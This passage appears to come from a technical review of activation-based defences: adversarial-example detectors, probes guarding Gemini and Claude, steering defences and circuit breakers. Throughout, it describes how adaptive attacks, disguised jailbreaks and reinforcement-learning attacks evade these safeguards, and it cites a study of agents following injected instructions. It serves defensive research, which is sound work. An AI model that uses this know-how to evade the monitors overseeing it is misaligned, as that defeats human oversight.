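The detection rates so far come from attacks aimed only at the classifier. An adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence, is a much harder test.

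In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. Some used activations, and others used pixels or outputs. Carlini and Wagner considered attackers who didn't know about the detector, attackers who knew its type but not its exact settings, and attackers who knew everything about it. All ten detectors failed against attackers with full knowledge. Six were also considerably weaker against attackers who didn't know about the detector than their designers had believed.

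On CIFAR-10, the altered images that got past the detectors looked the same as the originals to a person. Attackers had to make changes about five times as large to get past the toughest of the ten detectors, but these were still too small to see. Another detector, much like the nearest-neighbour and distance methods, estimated how common an image's activations were among training images of the same class. It was the most effective of the ten on handwritten digits but completely ineffective on CIFAR-10.

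The worked example helps explain why this happens. The detector flagged an image with hidden values of (3, 1.5), but that was only one of a huge number of possible altered images. If any of the others gets the wrong label and has hidden values near (3, 0.5), the detector will accept it, so an attacker who knows about the detector has a reason to look for one. Ilyas and colleagues' theory of fragile features suggests that such images should exist.

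Carlini and Wagner concluded that nobody had yet found a property that inherently separates adversarial images from ordinary ones. They advised designers to test detectors against the strongest known attacks, show that attackers who know about the detector still fail, and test on more than handwritten digits. They also advised reporting how many attacks a detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of ordinary images, because a detector with high overall accuracy can still raise many false alarms. They wanted designers to publish their code too, which the designers of seven of the ten detectors had not done.

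None of the three detectors described above was among the ten, so they need their own tests. Carrara and colleagues acknowledged in *ERCIM News* that they had tested their detector only against attackers who were unaware of it, and said they planned to study attackers who tried to evade it. They had also built a successor that tracks an image's distance from reference points through every layer, but the good results they reported for it were against commonly used attacks.

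Ma and colleagues did run an adaptive test. They argued that no practical detector can stop every attack and that the realistic aim is to make attacks much harder, so NIC selects at random from several versions of its checks. An attack with full knowledge of NIC failed every time when the researchers kept one of its settings within the range used in an earlier study, but succeeded 97% of the time on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 when they removed this limit.

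NIC did make the attack slower. Making one altered image took about 1 second without a detector, about 420 seconds against one version of NIC and about 1,200 seconds against three. Twenty minutes on a desktop computer is a small obstacle for a determined attacker. The effect on the images may matter more, because people could no longer recognise many of those that got past NIC. That would help where a person also looks at the image, but not in a fully automatic system.

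Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019) were more optimistic in *DLA*, reporting that adaptive attacks could not easily bypass their detector. The detector is a second network that takes the activations of the first network's fully connected layers as input, and they used it on images, text and audio. But in the thesis *Defending Neural Networks with Activation Analysis*, Sperl (2023) wrote that a general protection scheme was "still missing". The thesis also tests a successor that uses gradients, and plots how many steps an attacker needs before at least 80% of attacks succeed. This measures delay, much as the running times for NIC do.

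*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) reported that four of the best newer detectors caught none of the adaptive attacks on them.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The older detection rates are now mainly of historical interest because both the networks and the attacks have changed, but the basic finding that activations contain evidence of tampering has held up better. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) describes how an altered image's activations move gradually from the correct class to the wrong one through the layers. Its method uses this shift to detect the attack, then corrects the label by ignoring the last few layers and taking a vote among the more reliable middle layers. This fits what Carrara and colleagues found about the best layer for detection.

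Yun and colleagues' detector estimates the activations of earlier layers from those of the final hidden layer. The layers should be consistent for an ordinary image, so the estimates should be fairly accurate. An attack that abruptly changes the activations at one or two layers should cause a large error at those layers. A second test checks whether the final scores are unusually sensitive to changes in the activations. The method is similar to NIC, but it compares activations directly instead of using guesses about labels.

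Detection is still difficult, even with newer methods and standard attacks. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025) trained extra networks to group the activations of each class more tightly, then passed them to an older layer-by-layer detector. On a ResNet-50 under four attacks, this method had F1 scores between 77% and 89%. An F1 score combines the share of attacks that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, so these scores mean a fair number of missed attacks or false alarms.

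Harmless changes to an image also cause mistakes. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) used Mahalanobis distance to look for attacks on programs that recognise AI-generated faces. Real images that had only been JPEG-compressed, as most online photographs are, almost always scored as more abnormal than the attacked ones, giving an AUROC close to 0. The researchers then tried combining distances from five layers of a general-purpose image network. This worked well enough in a pilot with 100 images of each type to justify a full test, but it failed on the full set of 24,404 images, and they abandoned it.

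Reversing the detector's rule would not solve the problem, because the detector would then flag uncompressed real images. Distance from the normal range shows only that an image is unusual, which can happen for many innocent reasons. Lee and colleagues designed their method to find any kind of unusual image, including photographs of things the network had never learned to recognise.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports the clearest recent test of an adaptive attacker. A Mahalanobis detector caught 100% of altered CIFAR-10 images when the attacker didn't know about it and 0% when the attacker did. Evading it did not make the attack less successful or require larger changes to the image. The attacker didn't need to know the detector's settings, because the same images got past a second detector fitted to different data. The attack alters images heavily, so the figures may not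 carry over exactly to changes too small to see. Still, the result agrees with what Carlini and Wagner found for ten other detectors in 2017.

The same paper shows how a poor test can make a detector look strong. A version that measured the spread of each class separately seemed to resist the adaptive attack, but the researchers had chosen its threshold using the same images they used to fit it. It flagged 77% of new ordinary images, so it caught attacks mainly by rejecting most images. With a properly chosen threshold, it also caught none of the adaptive attacks. A nearest-neighbour detector did even worse, missing tampered images even when the attacker made no effort to avoid it.

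One recent detector withstood its designers' own adaptive attacks, but it doesn't use activations. The detector in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) measures how far the winning label's score is ahead of the others. An estimate of how quickly the network's scores can change as the image changes limits how large a lead an attacker can give a wrong label with a small change, so the detector flags images where the lead is too small. Adaptive attacks fooled both the classifier and the detector in none of the CIFAR-10 tests and at most 2.8% of the ImageNet tests. The method depends on the attacker staying within a stated limit on the size of the change, which an attacker who adds a large patch has no reason to do.

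Testing has improved only in part. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors from one network to another, acknowledges that adaptive attacks often defeat detectors that otherwise seem reliable, so its final test uses attacks that target the classifier and the detector together. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) compares its detector with Lee and colleagues' method, and its CIFAR-10 tests use the same four attacks that they used in 2018. Beating an older detector on those attacks shows some progress, but it is weak evidence that the new detector would withstand an attacker who is trying to evade it.

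Some researchers have moved from image classifiers to language models that accept images. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to turn such a model's activations into features and selects those that respond to attacks. It sets the detection threshold so that about 2% of clean images are wrongly flagged, which makes its results easier to compare with those of other methods. It tests the detector on familiar images, on images from a different collection and on attacks that were not used to choose the features. None of these tests includes an attacker who knows about the detector. Probes on language models need to be tested against such an attacker just as much.

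## How do activation probes protect deployed language models?

A company that runs a language model already computes a hidden state for every token of every request. It can therefore train a probe to recognise harmful requests from these states and run it on all traffic with very little extra computation. Google and Anthropic each published a detailed study of such a system in January 2026. The probes in both studies read activations without changing them. When a probe flags a request, the company can block the reply or send the request to a slower and more accurate check.

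### Scoring one token

The simplest design is the linear probe. For a hidden state h, it computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, and w·h is the weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. The constant b shifts the total up or down. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns the total z into a probability p, with 0 becoming 0.5 and larger totals getting closer to 1. For example, if h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, 2) and b = −1, the total is 2 − 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 1.5 and p is 0.82. Training adjusts w and b, but not the language model's own weights, until p is high for examples labelled harmful and low for the others.

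*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), a study from Anthropic, estimates the computation needed for a probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model. It assumes the model has 46 layers with 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. The probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each number, so it performs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate classifier built on a small language model with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

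The probe saves computation only if the hidden states are already available. By the same arithmetic, running the 27-billion-weight model just to supply the probe would take about 54 billion operations per token, much more than the small classifier would need.

### Combining the scores of many tokens

A prompt has many tokens, so a probe needs a rule for turning their scores into one verdict. One option is to read only the final token, whose hidden state can contain information from everything before it. *Before the Last Token* (2026) reports that probes of this kind miss some harmful requests wrapped in other text. Widening the probe's middle layer from 64 to 1,024 units did not reliably help. It raised the detection rate from 72.2% to 78.0% on a Llama model but lowered it from 63.6% to 55.7% on OLMo3.

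Most probes score every token and combine the results. Suppose that a total above 0 triggers an alarm, and that a prompt contains 980 harmless tokens scoring −2 each and a 20-token harmful passage scoring 4 each. The average is

(980 × −2 + 20 × 4) / 1,000 = −1.88

and p is only 0.13, so the harmless text hides the harmful passage. Taking the highest score instead gives 4, which triggers the alarm. But the highest score would also trigger an alarm for a harmless prompt in which a single alarming word scores 5 and the other 999 tokens score −2.

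A moving window is a compromise. It averages each run of, say, ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average, so one odd word is not enough to trigger an alarm. An attention probe learns a second set of weights that determines how much each token counts:

score = (sum of e^(q·h) × (v·h) over all tokens) / (sum of e^(q·h) over all tokens)

In this formula, v·h is a token's score and e^(q·h) is its importance. The table assumes that the probe has learned to give alarming tokens 50 times the importance of the others.

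| Rule | Prompt with a harmful passage | Harmless prompt with one alarming word |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | −1.88 | −1.99 |
| Highest token | 4 | 5 |
| Highest 10-token average | 4 | −1.3 |
| Attention | 1.03 | −1.67 |

Attention gives the right answer for both prompts here, but it can still fail on much longer ones. If the same 20-token passage appears in a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the attention score falls to −1.94 because there are enough harmless tokens to outweigh the passage. Using the highest token score instead can cause false alarms on long prompts, which have more chances to contain a stray high score.

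All of these rules take little compute. Even an attention probe only has to update two running totals, the top and bottom of the fraction, as each token arrives. However, a simple probe scores each hidden state separately, so it cannot compare what different tokens contain. In *Speculative Probing*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) get around this by reusing a small module that many recent models have for drafting several tokens ahead. They add a trained vector to the end of the text, which turns the module into a classifier of the whole sequence. On multilingual prompts, this classifier matched or beat safety classifiers with 8 billion weights.

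### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read hidden states from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processed the user's input, but did not check its replies. These requests are hard to detect because a request to exploit a weakness in a program can look a lot like a request to fix one.

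Real traffic is more varied than any training set, so the team tested the probes on prompts unlike those used in training. The 3,175 training examples were mostly short. The team used a separate validation set to choose each probe's alarm threshold. Its ordinary prompts had nothing to do with coding, while the short ordinary prompts in the test set were all about coding. Only the test set included long prompts, known jailbreaks and "adaptive red teaming", in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks to disguise them.

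The team made the long prompts by adding code from several software projects to a short request. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The team discarded 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because their underlying requests matched requests in the training data.

The main measure is a weighted error rate, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic has a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a legitimate security question 2. The table shows some of the results.

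| Detector | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Adaptive red-teaming prompts missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Highest token, 20 sets of weights | 82.1% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 38.5% | 38.14% |
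| Selected probe (attention with moving window) | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The averaging probe missed almost every long attack, as expected from the arithmetic above, and the plain attention probe did little better. A version that took the highest-scoring token for each of 20 sets of weights caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts.

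The selected probe computes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest. It missed only 3% of long attacks, although it had never trained on long prompts. Training a plain attention probe on long prompts gave similar results but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, given written instructions for spotting cyberattacks, had a somewhat lower weighted error than the selected probe but cost over 10,000 times as much to run. The probe also flagged fewer legitimate short questions about security (6.7%, compared with 14.1% for Gemini). The error bars are wide, so the ranking of the best detectors is uncertain.

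Despite its low weighted error, the probe missed 42% of the adaptive red-teaming prompts and 26% of the attacks that unfolded over several turns of conversation. These misses have a limited effect on that error because false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks. This weighting is reasonable for a service where attacks are rare, but it strongly affects the rates of both false alarms and missed attacks. With an earlier weighting that gave missed attacks a fifth of their final weight, the same design flagged 0.2% of ordinary short prompts instead of 0.7%, but missed 70% of the adaptive prompts. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

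The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the best versions, to try about 2,500 probe designs. The best one used a form of the highest-token rule, which AlphaEvolve found on its own. Its weighted error was 2.53%, statistically indistinguishable from the selected probe's. Design mattered far more than luck in training. Switching from the averaging probe to the best design reduced the error 13 times as much as picking the best of 100 training runs typically did.

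### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A company can combine a probe with a language model that takes more compute to run. In this arrangement, called a cascade, the probe checks every prompt and passes only some to the language model. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds. Their system accepts prompts that score below the lower one, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash for classification.

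The best cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone and sent fewer than 10% of prompts to Flash (the paper gives 8% in one place and about 3% in another). A cascade could also beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Sending more prompts to Flash than the best cascade did made the results worse, because the probe was sometimes right where Flash was wrong.

A cascade helps most when the prompts the probe misclassifies have scores near its decision threshold. If the probe scores an attack as clearly harmless, the cascade doesn't send it to the language model for a second check.

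### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade to stop Claude from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, were separate language models that checked prompts and replies. Anthropic had trained them on artificial examples based on written rules about what to allow. The team first replaced them with a single classifier that checks each reply together with its prompt. This caught more attacks but used 50% more computation, so the team looked for ways to avoid running it on every exchange.

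Their probe reads all layers of the protected model at once and produces a new score for each token as the model writes. During training, the team averaged the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens so that a single spike would count for less. In use, the system keeps a running average instead:

new average = a × latest score + (1 − a) × old average

where a is a fraction between 0 and 1. This has a similar effect but requires storing only one number.

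The labels apply to whole conversations, but a harmful conversation may begin harmlessly. If training treated every token in it as harmful, the probe would learn to flag innocent openings. The team therefore weighted each token in proportion to e^z, where z is the token's smoothed score. Low-scoring tokens then have hardly any effect on training, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation is penalised heavily. This weighting suits a system in which a single alarm stops the reply.

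The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to break Anthropic's safeguards. They set thresholds so that each detector would block 0.1% of a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks. It did better than a small external classifier and almost as well as one built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Using fewer layers, or leaving out either the smoothing or the weighting, made it worse. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

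The probe and the external classifiers tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Unlike in Google's cascade, the probe's score still counts at this stage:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

For example, if the probe gives 2, indicating possible harm, and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25, so the classifier's score outweighs the probe's.

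Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, in a "shadow deployment", which records what a system would do without letting it affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the full system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of the queries that the probe escalated.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
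|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for prompt and reply | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The headline 40-fold reduction in compute compares the final system with the most compute-intensive one in the table. The reduction is about 29-fold compared with the 2025 design and 8-fold compared with the cascade of two language models. The final system's refusal rate is well below the 0.38% that Anthropic originally reported for its 2025 system, but the cascade without a probe refused even less, so the probe's clearest benefit was that it used little compute.

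People also spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the final system, with rewards of up to $35,000. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. It took 30 hours to find. Nobody found a method that got all eight answers in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

This is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but weak evidence that it is harder to break than the cascade without a probe. At that cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would have revealed about 1.7 serious weaknesses, so finding only one could easily be chance. At the 2025 design's rate, they would have revealed about 3.7, so an improvement over that design is more likely.

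Google and Anthropic built these probes with full access to their own models, so they could compare layers, label examples from their own traffic and run the probes inside the system that generates the replies. An outside researcher using an ordinary API could not have built either system.

### Why a high AUROC may not be enough

Researchers often summarise a probe's performance by its AUROC, which covers every threshold, but a deployed system uses only one. Suppose that six of 100 harmless prompts score higher than every attack, and every attack scores higher than the other 94. The AUROC is 0.94, but any threshold that flags at most five of the harmless prompts misses every attack.

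In one test in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) used a probe to predict whether an AI agent would follow malicious instructions. The test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out tasks with tools and encounters such instructions in the results. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but with a threshold meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions. When Gao aimed for a 10% false-alarm rate, two of the monitors had actual rates of 18.7% and 20.0%.

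The test was small, and each case combined ten attempts at the same task, so the figures don't apply to an agent that tries once. On two of Gao's other benchmarks, probes did improve detection at low false-alarm rates. Monitors that combined activations with visible information such as text caught 64% and 72% of positive cases at a 5% false-alarm rate.

False alarms also build up when a system checks the same task repeatedly. If each check has a false-alarm rate of p and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

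1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% after five checks, 40% after ten and 64% after twenty. Developers therefore have to measure false alarms over whole tasks or conversations as well as single checks.

Measuring a low false-alarm rate requires a lot of data. By Gao's formula, it takes at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95% confident that a threshold keeps false alarms below 5%, and about 6,000 to be equally confident that it keeps them below 0.05%. Collecting that many is easy for a company with millions of users but much harder for a researcher who has to do it by hand.

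### What do the probes respond to?

A probe trained on requests for weapons instructions and requests for cake recipes could separate them perfectly by detecting the topic of weapons, but it would then block a historian or a safety inspector who asks about weapons. Several audits found that real probes rely on similar clues. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes learned the typical phrasing and vocabulary of malicious prompts, and did poorly once the researchers controlled for those patterns. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a probe on an early layer that separated two collections of harmless text better than it separated harmful text from harmless text, so it was partly detecting which collection a text came from.

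*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tests the effect of topic most directly. Schwarz trained probes on five open-weight models with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from standard collections. On new requests from similar sources, the probes separated harmful from harmless almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999. Schwarz also tested them on 70 pairs of requests that had the same topic and a similar form but asked for different things. For example, one request might be to adapt malware for an attack, and the other to analyse it for an authorised investigation.

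The AUROC fell to between 0.70 and 0.86. At the original thresholds, the probes still caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests, but they also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. The probe on a Llama model blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests. On XSTest, a standard set of harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, the same probes blocked at most 1.2%, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the problem.

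The probes still scored the harmful request higher than its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. But the topic also affected the scores, so no single threshold worked well for all topics. For example, if the harmful and harmless requests score 9 and 7 in one pair and 6 and 4 in another, a threshold low enough to catch the harmful 6 also blocks the harmless 7. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using other matched pairs, the average of the two error rates was 23% to 33%.

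These probes were simple, and the fitting method affected how many harmless requests they blocked and how many harmful ones they missed. Three other kinds of classifier, trained on the same activations and requests, blocked at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

Production probes have a similar weakness. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026), several of them from Anthropic, found that probes like Anthropic's often relied on a few high-scoring tokens. Technical terms in a legitimate conversation about biology could therefore set off a false alarm.

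Other results suggest probes can detect more than wording. He and colleagues trained probes on ordinary text and tested them on text in five simple ciphers. The probes performed close to chance while the language model could not read the ciphers. After the researchers trained the model to read them, the same probes reached an AUROC of up to 0.989 without retraining. The visible words had changed completely, so the probes must have been using something the model worked out from the text, though this could be the topic rather than the writer's intent.

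*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports more encouraging results. In each of 12 models, 100 examples of each class were enough to fit a direction that separated harmful from harmless prompts, and this also worked on three benchmarks not used for fitting. But the direction depended heavily on how the researchers read the activations. Reading the last token and taking the highest values over all tokens gave two directions almost at right angles, and removing one left the other essentially intact. So there was no single "harmful intent" signal, and the name describes how the researchers labelled the prompts.

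### How far does better training data help?

In Schwarz's tests, training probes on matched pairs of harmful and legitimate requests solved much of the problem. Probes trained on pairs from three of the models reached AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on unseen pairs and 0.930 to 0.982 on two other sets of pairs. The activations therefore already contained the information needed to tell the two kinds of request apart, but the probes had not learned to use it from their original training data. Text-only classifiers also reached 0.908 to 0.955 after training on matched pairs. Language models wrote the pairs, so consistent differences in wording may have made the task easier than it would be with real users.

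Fitting probes on a wider range of requests may help even without matched pairs. Schwarz fitted some probes on requests from 43 categories, using methods that also accounted for how activations normally vary. These probes caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in the 70 pairs and blocked 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. This was a large improvement, but both the data and the method had changed, so the data may not account for all of it. On the other three sets of pairs, the probes blocked fewer harmless requests but caught only 56% to 91% of the harmful ones.

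Training a probe on more harmless examples does not remove every false alarm. Anthropic's training data already included many legitimate scientific conversations, but He and colleagues still found errors caused by technical terms. They averaged the scores of the eight highest-scoring windows instead of relying mainly on the top one, and penalised uneven scores in harmless conversations during training. At a 1% false-alarm rate, this raised the detection rate by about 36% relative to strong existing probes. Long expert conversations full of technical terms remained difficult because they can produce high scores in many windows.

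Another approach is to change the model's task before the probe reads its activations. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) adds an instruction to classify the request, which improved detection on benchmarks the probe was not trained on. Even an instruction with no meaningful criterion helped rank the prompts, and naming the real criterion improved detection at low false-alarm rates. The paper does not establish why asking the model to classify has this effect.

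Some decisions seem to need more than a better-trained probe. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors meant to decide whether a situation breaks a written rule. The probe had an AUROC of 0.952 with the correct rule in the text and 0.955 with no rule. Replacing the rule with one from an unrelated field made no difference either. The probe had learned to recognise situations that sounded like violations, regardless of the rule.

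They then built a test that can't be answered from the rule or the situation alone. For example, one rule might require deleting data within 90 days, and another might require keeping it for at least 90 days. Keeping data for 400 days breaks only the first rule, and deleting it after 30 days breaks only the second. On 800 cases of this type, existing probes scored between 0.50 and 0.54, close to guessing. The best probe trained on the new cases reached only 0.67.

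Separate safety classifiers did no better than the existing probes, and neither did a language model that had to answer immediately. When the same model could reason step by step, it scored 0.849 on a sample of the cases. The sample was small and reasoning used more computation, but the result suggests combining the two methods. A probe can pick out the requests that resemble violations with little computation, and a model with time to reason can then check them against the rule.

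## Can a defence work by changing activations?

When a probe flags a jailbreak, the company still has to block the reply. Other defences change the activations so that the model itself refuses. A company can do this each time the model runs, which is called steering, or retrain the model so that its weights produce different activations. Both approaches stop many jailbreaks, but they often make the model worse at harmless tasks, and attackers have completely broken one of the best-known examples.

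### How steering works

Steering adds a fixed list of numbers to a hidden state:

h' = h + a·v

Here h is the hidden state, v is a direction and a is the strength of the push. Suppose h = (2, 1), and v = (0.6, 0.8) is a direction that makes refusal more likely. With a = 1.5, the new hidden state is

h' = (2 + 1.5 × 0.6, 1 + 1.5 × 0.8) = (2.9, 2.2)

The component along v was 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0, and it is now 2.9 × 0.6 + 2.2 × 0.8 = 3.5. It rises by exactly a, because v has length 1. The later layers then process (2.9, 2.2) as usual. The vector v is often a difference between two averages, like the refusal direction that Prakash and colleagues measured.

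A large value of a damages ordinary answers for two reasons. First, directions overlap. If v has an overlap of 0.2 with the direction for an unrelated feature, steering with a = 1.5 changes that feature's reading by 0.3, which may not matter, but a = 15 changes it by 3. Second, a strong push outweighs everything else in the hidden state. With a = 15, (2, 1) becomes (11, 13), which points almost exactly along v. Most language models rescale hidden states to a standard size before each layer uses them, so the later layers would receive nearly the same numbers whatever the user had typed.

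Even moderate steering for harmless purposes can have side effects. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that steering models to be more willing to help, or to answer in a particular data format, also made them refuse fewer harmful requests. For Llama 2 7B, steering towards helpfulness lowered the refusal rate from 90% to 83%.

### CC-Delta as a defence

CC-Delta, which uses an SAE to find features that jailbreaks consistently shift, is also a steering defence. It converts a hidden state into SAE features, moves the selected features back by a multiple of their average shift, and converts the result back into a hidden state. An SAE never rebuilds activations perfectly, so CC-Delta also adds back whatever the SAE lost. On Llama 3.1 8B, jailbreaks weakened all 25 of the top-ranked features, and 19 of them were never active inside a jailbreak, so the defence there mostly turns features back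 up.

Assogba and colleagues tested CC-Delta on four small open-weight models with 13 kinds of jailbreak. They applied 12 of these to 404 harmful requests that they had not used to build the defence, which made 4,848 test prompts. CC-Delta had learned from only five of the 12, and six of the other seven rewrite the request completely. The 13th, PAIR, uses a language model to revise a jailbreak up to 20 times in response to the target's replies.

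The safety score is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the replies, rated by two automatic graders. The usefulness score is the average of three tests: general knowledge, following instructions, and how well written the replies are. Steering can always make a model safer by making it less useful, so the table shows the safest setting at which none of the three test scores fell by more than 10 points. Each cell gives safety, then usefulness.

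| Model | No defence | CC-Delta | Steering on raw activations | Reminder in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 / 74.2 | 63.3 / 70.7 | 60.4 / 70.5 | 60.1 / 74.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 / 84.4 | 70.5 / 80.5 | 70.1 / 80.7 | 63.8 / 84.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 / 84.2 | 74.1 / 80.3 | 67.4 / 84.2 | 77.3 / 84.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 / 84.7 | 70.4 / 79.5 | 57.3 / 80.8 | 64.1 / 85.1 |

CC-Delta raised safety by 7 to 17 points and lowered usefulness by 3 to 5. Most of the loss was in instruction following, which fell by 7 to 9 points. Steering on raw activations, without an SAE, was about as good as CC-Delta on Gemma 2 9B and clearly worse on Llama and Qwen. On jailbreaks that neither method had learned from, CC-Delta did better on all four models.

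The reminder is only a few sentences telling the model to be responsible. It barely reduced the model's usefulness, and it made Llama safer than CC-Delta did. A defence that requires an SAE and access to hidden states should outperform the reminder by a clear margin.

With no limit on how much usefulness the models could lose, CC-Delta reached a safety score of about 99 on every model. But instruction-following scores fell to between 24 and 30, and writing scores fell to between 0 and 20. The models were safe mostly because they no longer produced readable text.

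PAIR was much harder to stop. It cut the safety scores of the undefended models to between 17 and 22. Under the 10-point limit, CC-Delta raised these to between 25 and 36, compared with 18 to 24 for steering on raw activations. OpenAI's moderation service, which reads only text, scored 36 to 39 when it filtered the prompts, higher than CC-Delta on all four models. When Assogba and colleagues raised the limit to 25 points, CC-Delta scored higher than the service on three of the four. The comparison somewhat favours the moderation service, because the usefulness scores do not account for any harmless prompts it would block.

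Newer methods try to change activations only when the input is a jailbreak attempt. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) trains a steering adjustment that is close to zero for ordinary activations and strong near those of jailbreaks. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that accept images. On one such model, stronger steering made altered images less effective as jailbreaks, while the model's usefulness stayed about the same. In November, *TERM* (2026) reported blocking more jailbreaks than seven other run-time defences on three models, with fewer unnecessary refusals. If these results hold up, steering does not have to cause the damage that CC-Delta does at high strengths.

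### Circuit breakers

Retraining makes the change permanent, so the company doesn't have to intervene each time the model runs. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained models to disrupt the hidden states that lead to harmful replies. They reasoned that attackers can ask for bomb instructions in countless ways, but a model has to pass through similar hidden states to write them. A defence that disrupts those states would not have to be designed for a particular attack.

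The training compares the new model with a frozen copy of the original. On harmful text, it penalises

max(0, cosine similarity of the old and new hidden states)

The penalty disappears once the old and new hidden states are at right angles. For example, if the old state was (2, 1), a new state of (−1, 2) incurs no penalty. On harmless text, the training instead penalises any distance between the old and new states, so that ordinary behaviour stays the same. When the retrained model starts on a harmful reply, its hidden states diverge from the original model's and the text usually becomes incoherent.

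In the first tests of circuit breakers, the share of harmful requests that Llama 3 8B complied with fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, averaged over direct requests and nine kinds of attack. The model's scores on standard tests fell by less than 1%. Zou and colleagues also compared circuit breakers with two probes that stopped the reply as soon as any token looked harmful, setting the probes so that both defences refused 6.2% of ordinary chats. Over five settings, attacks succeeded 32.6% of the time with no defence, 6.8% with the better probe and 3.1% with circuit breakers. In these tests, changing activations worked better than reading them, even though the attackers were not trying to evade the probes.

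*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) later defeated circuit breakers using reinforcement learning, which rewards an attacking model for each success. It reached a 100% success rate on a standard set of harmful requests. The defended model must therefore still be able to produce harmful replies through hidden states that its training did not disrupt, which undermines the original argument that the defence would work against any attack.

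Assogba and colleagues also found that circuit breakers had severe side effects on some models. Instruction-following scores fell by 19 points on Gemma 2 2B and 46 on Gemma 2 9B, but only 3 on Qwen and not at all on Llama. The writing score dropped below 4 on three of the four models, but this is weaker evidence of harm to ordinary use because the score comes from replies to harmful requests, where broken text is the intended result.

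Zou and colleagues point out that circuit breakers would not protect an image classifier. The method works by disrupting a harmful kind of output, and no label is harmful in itself.

### Training against altered hidden states

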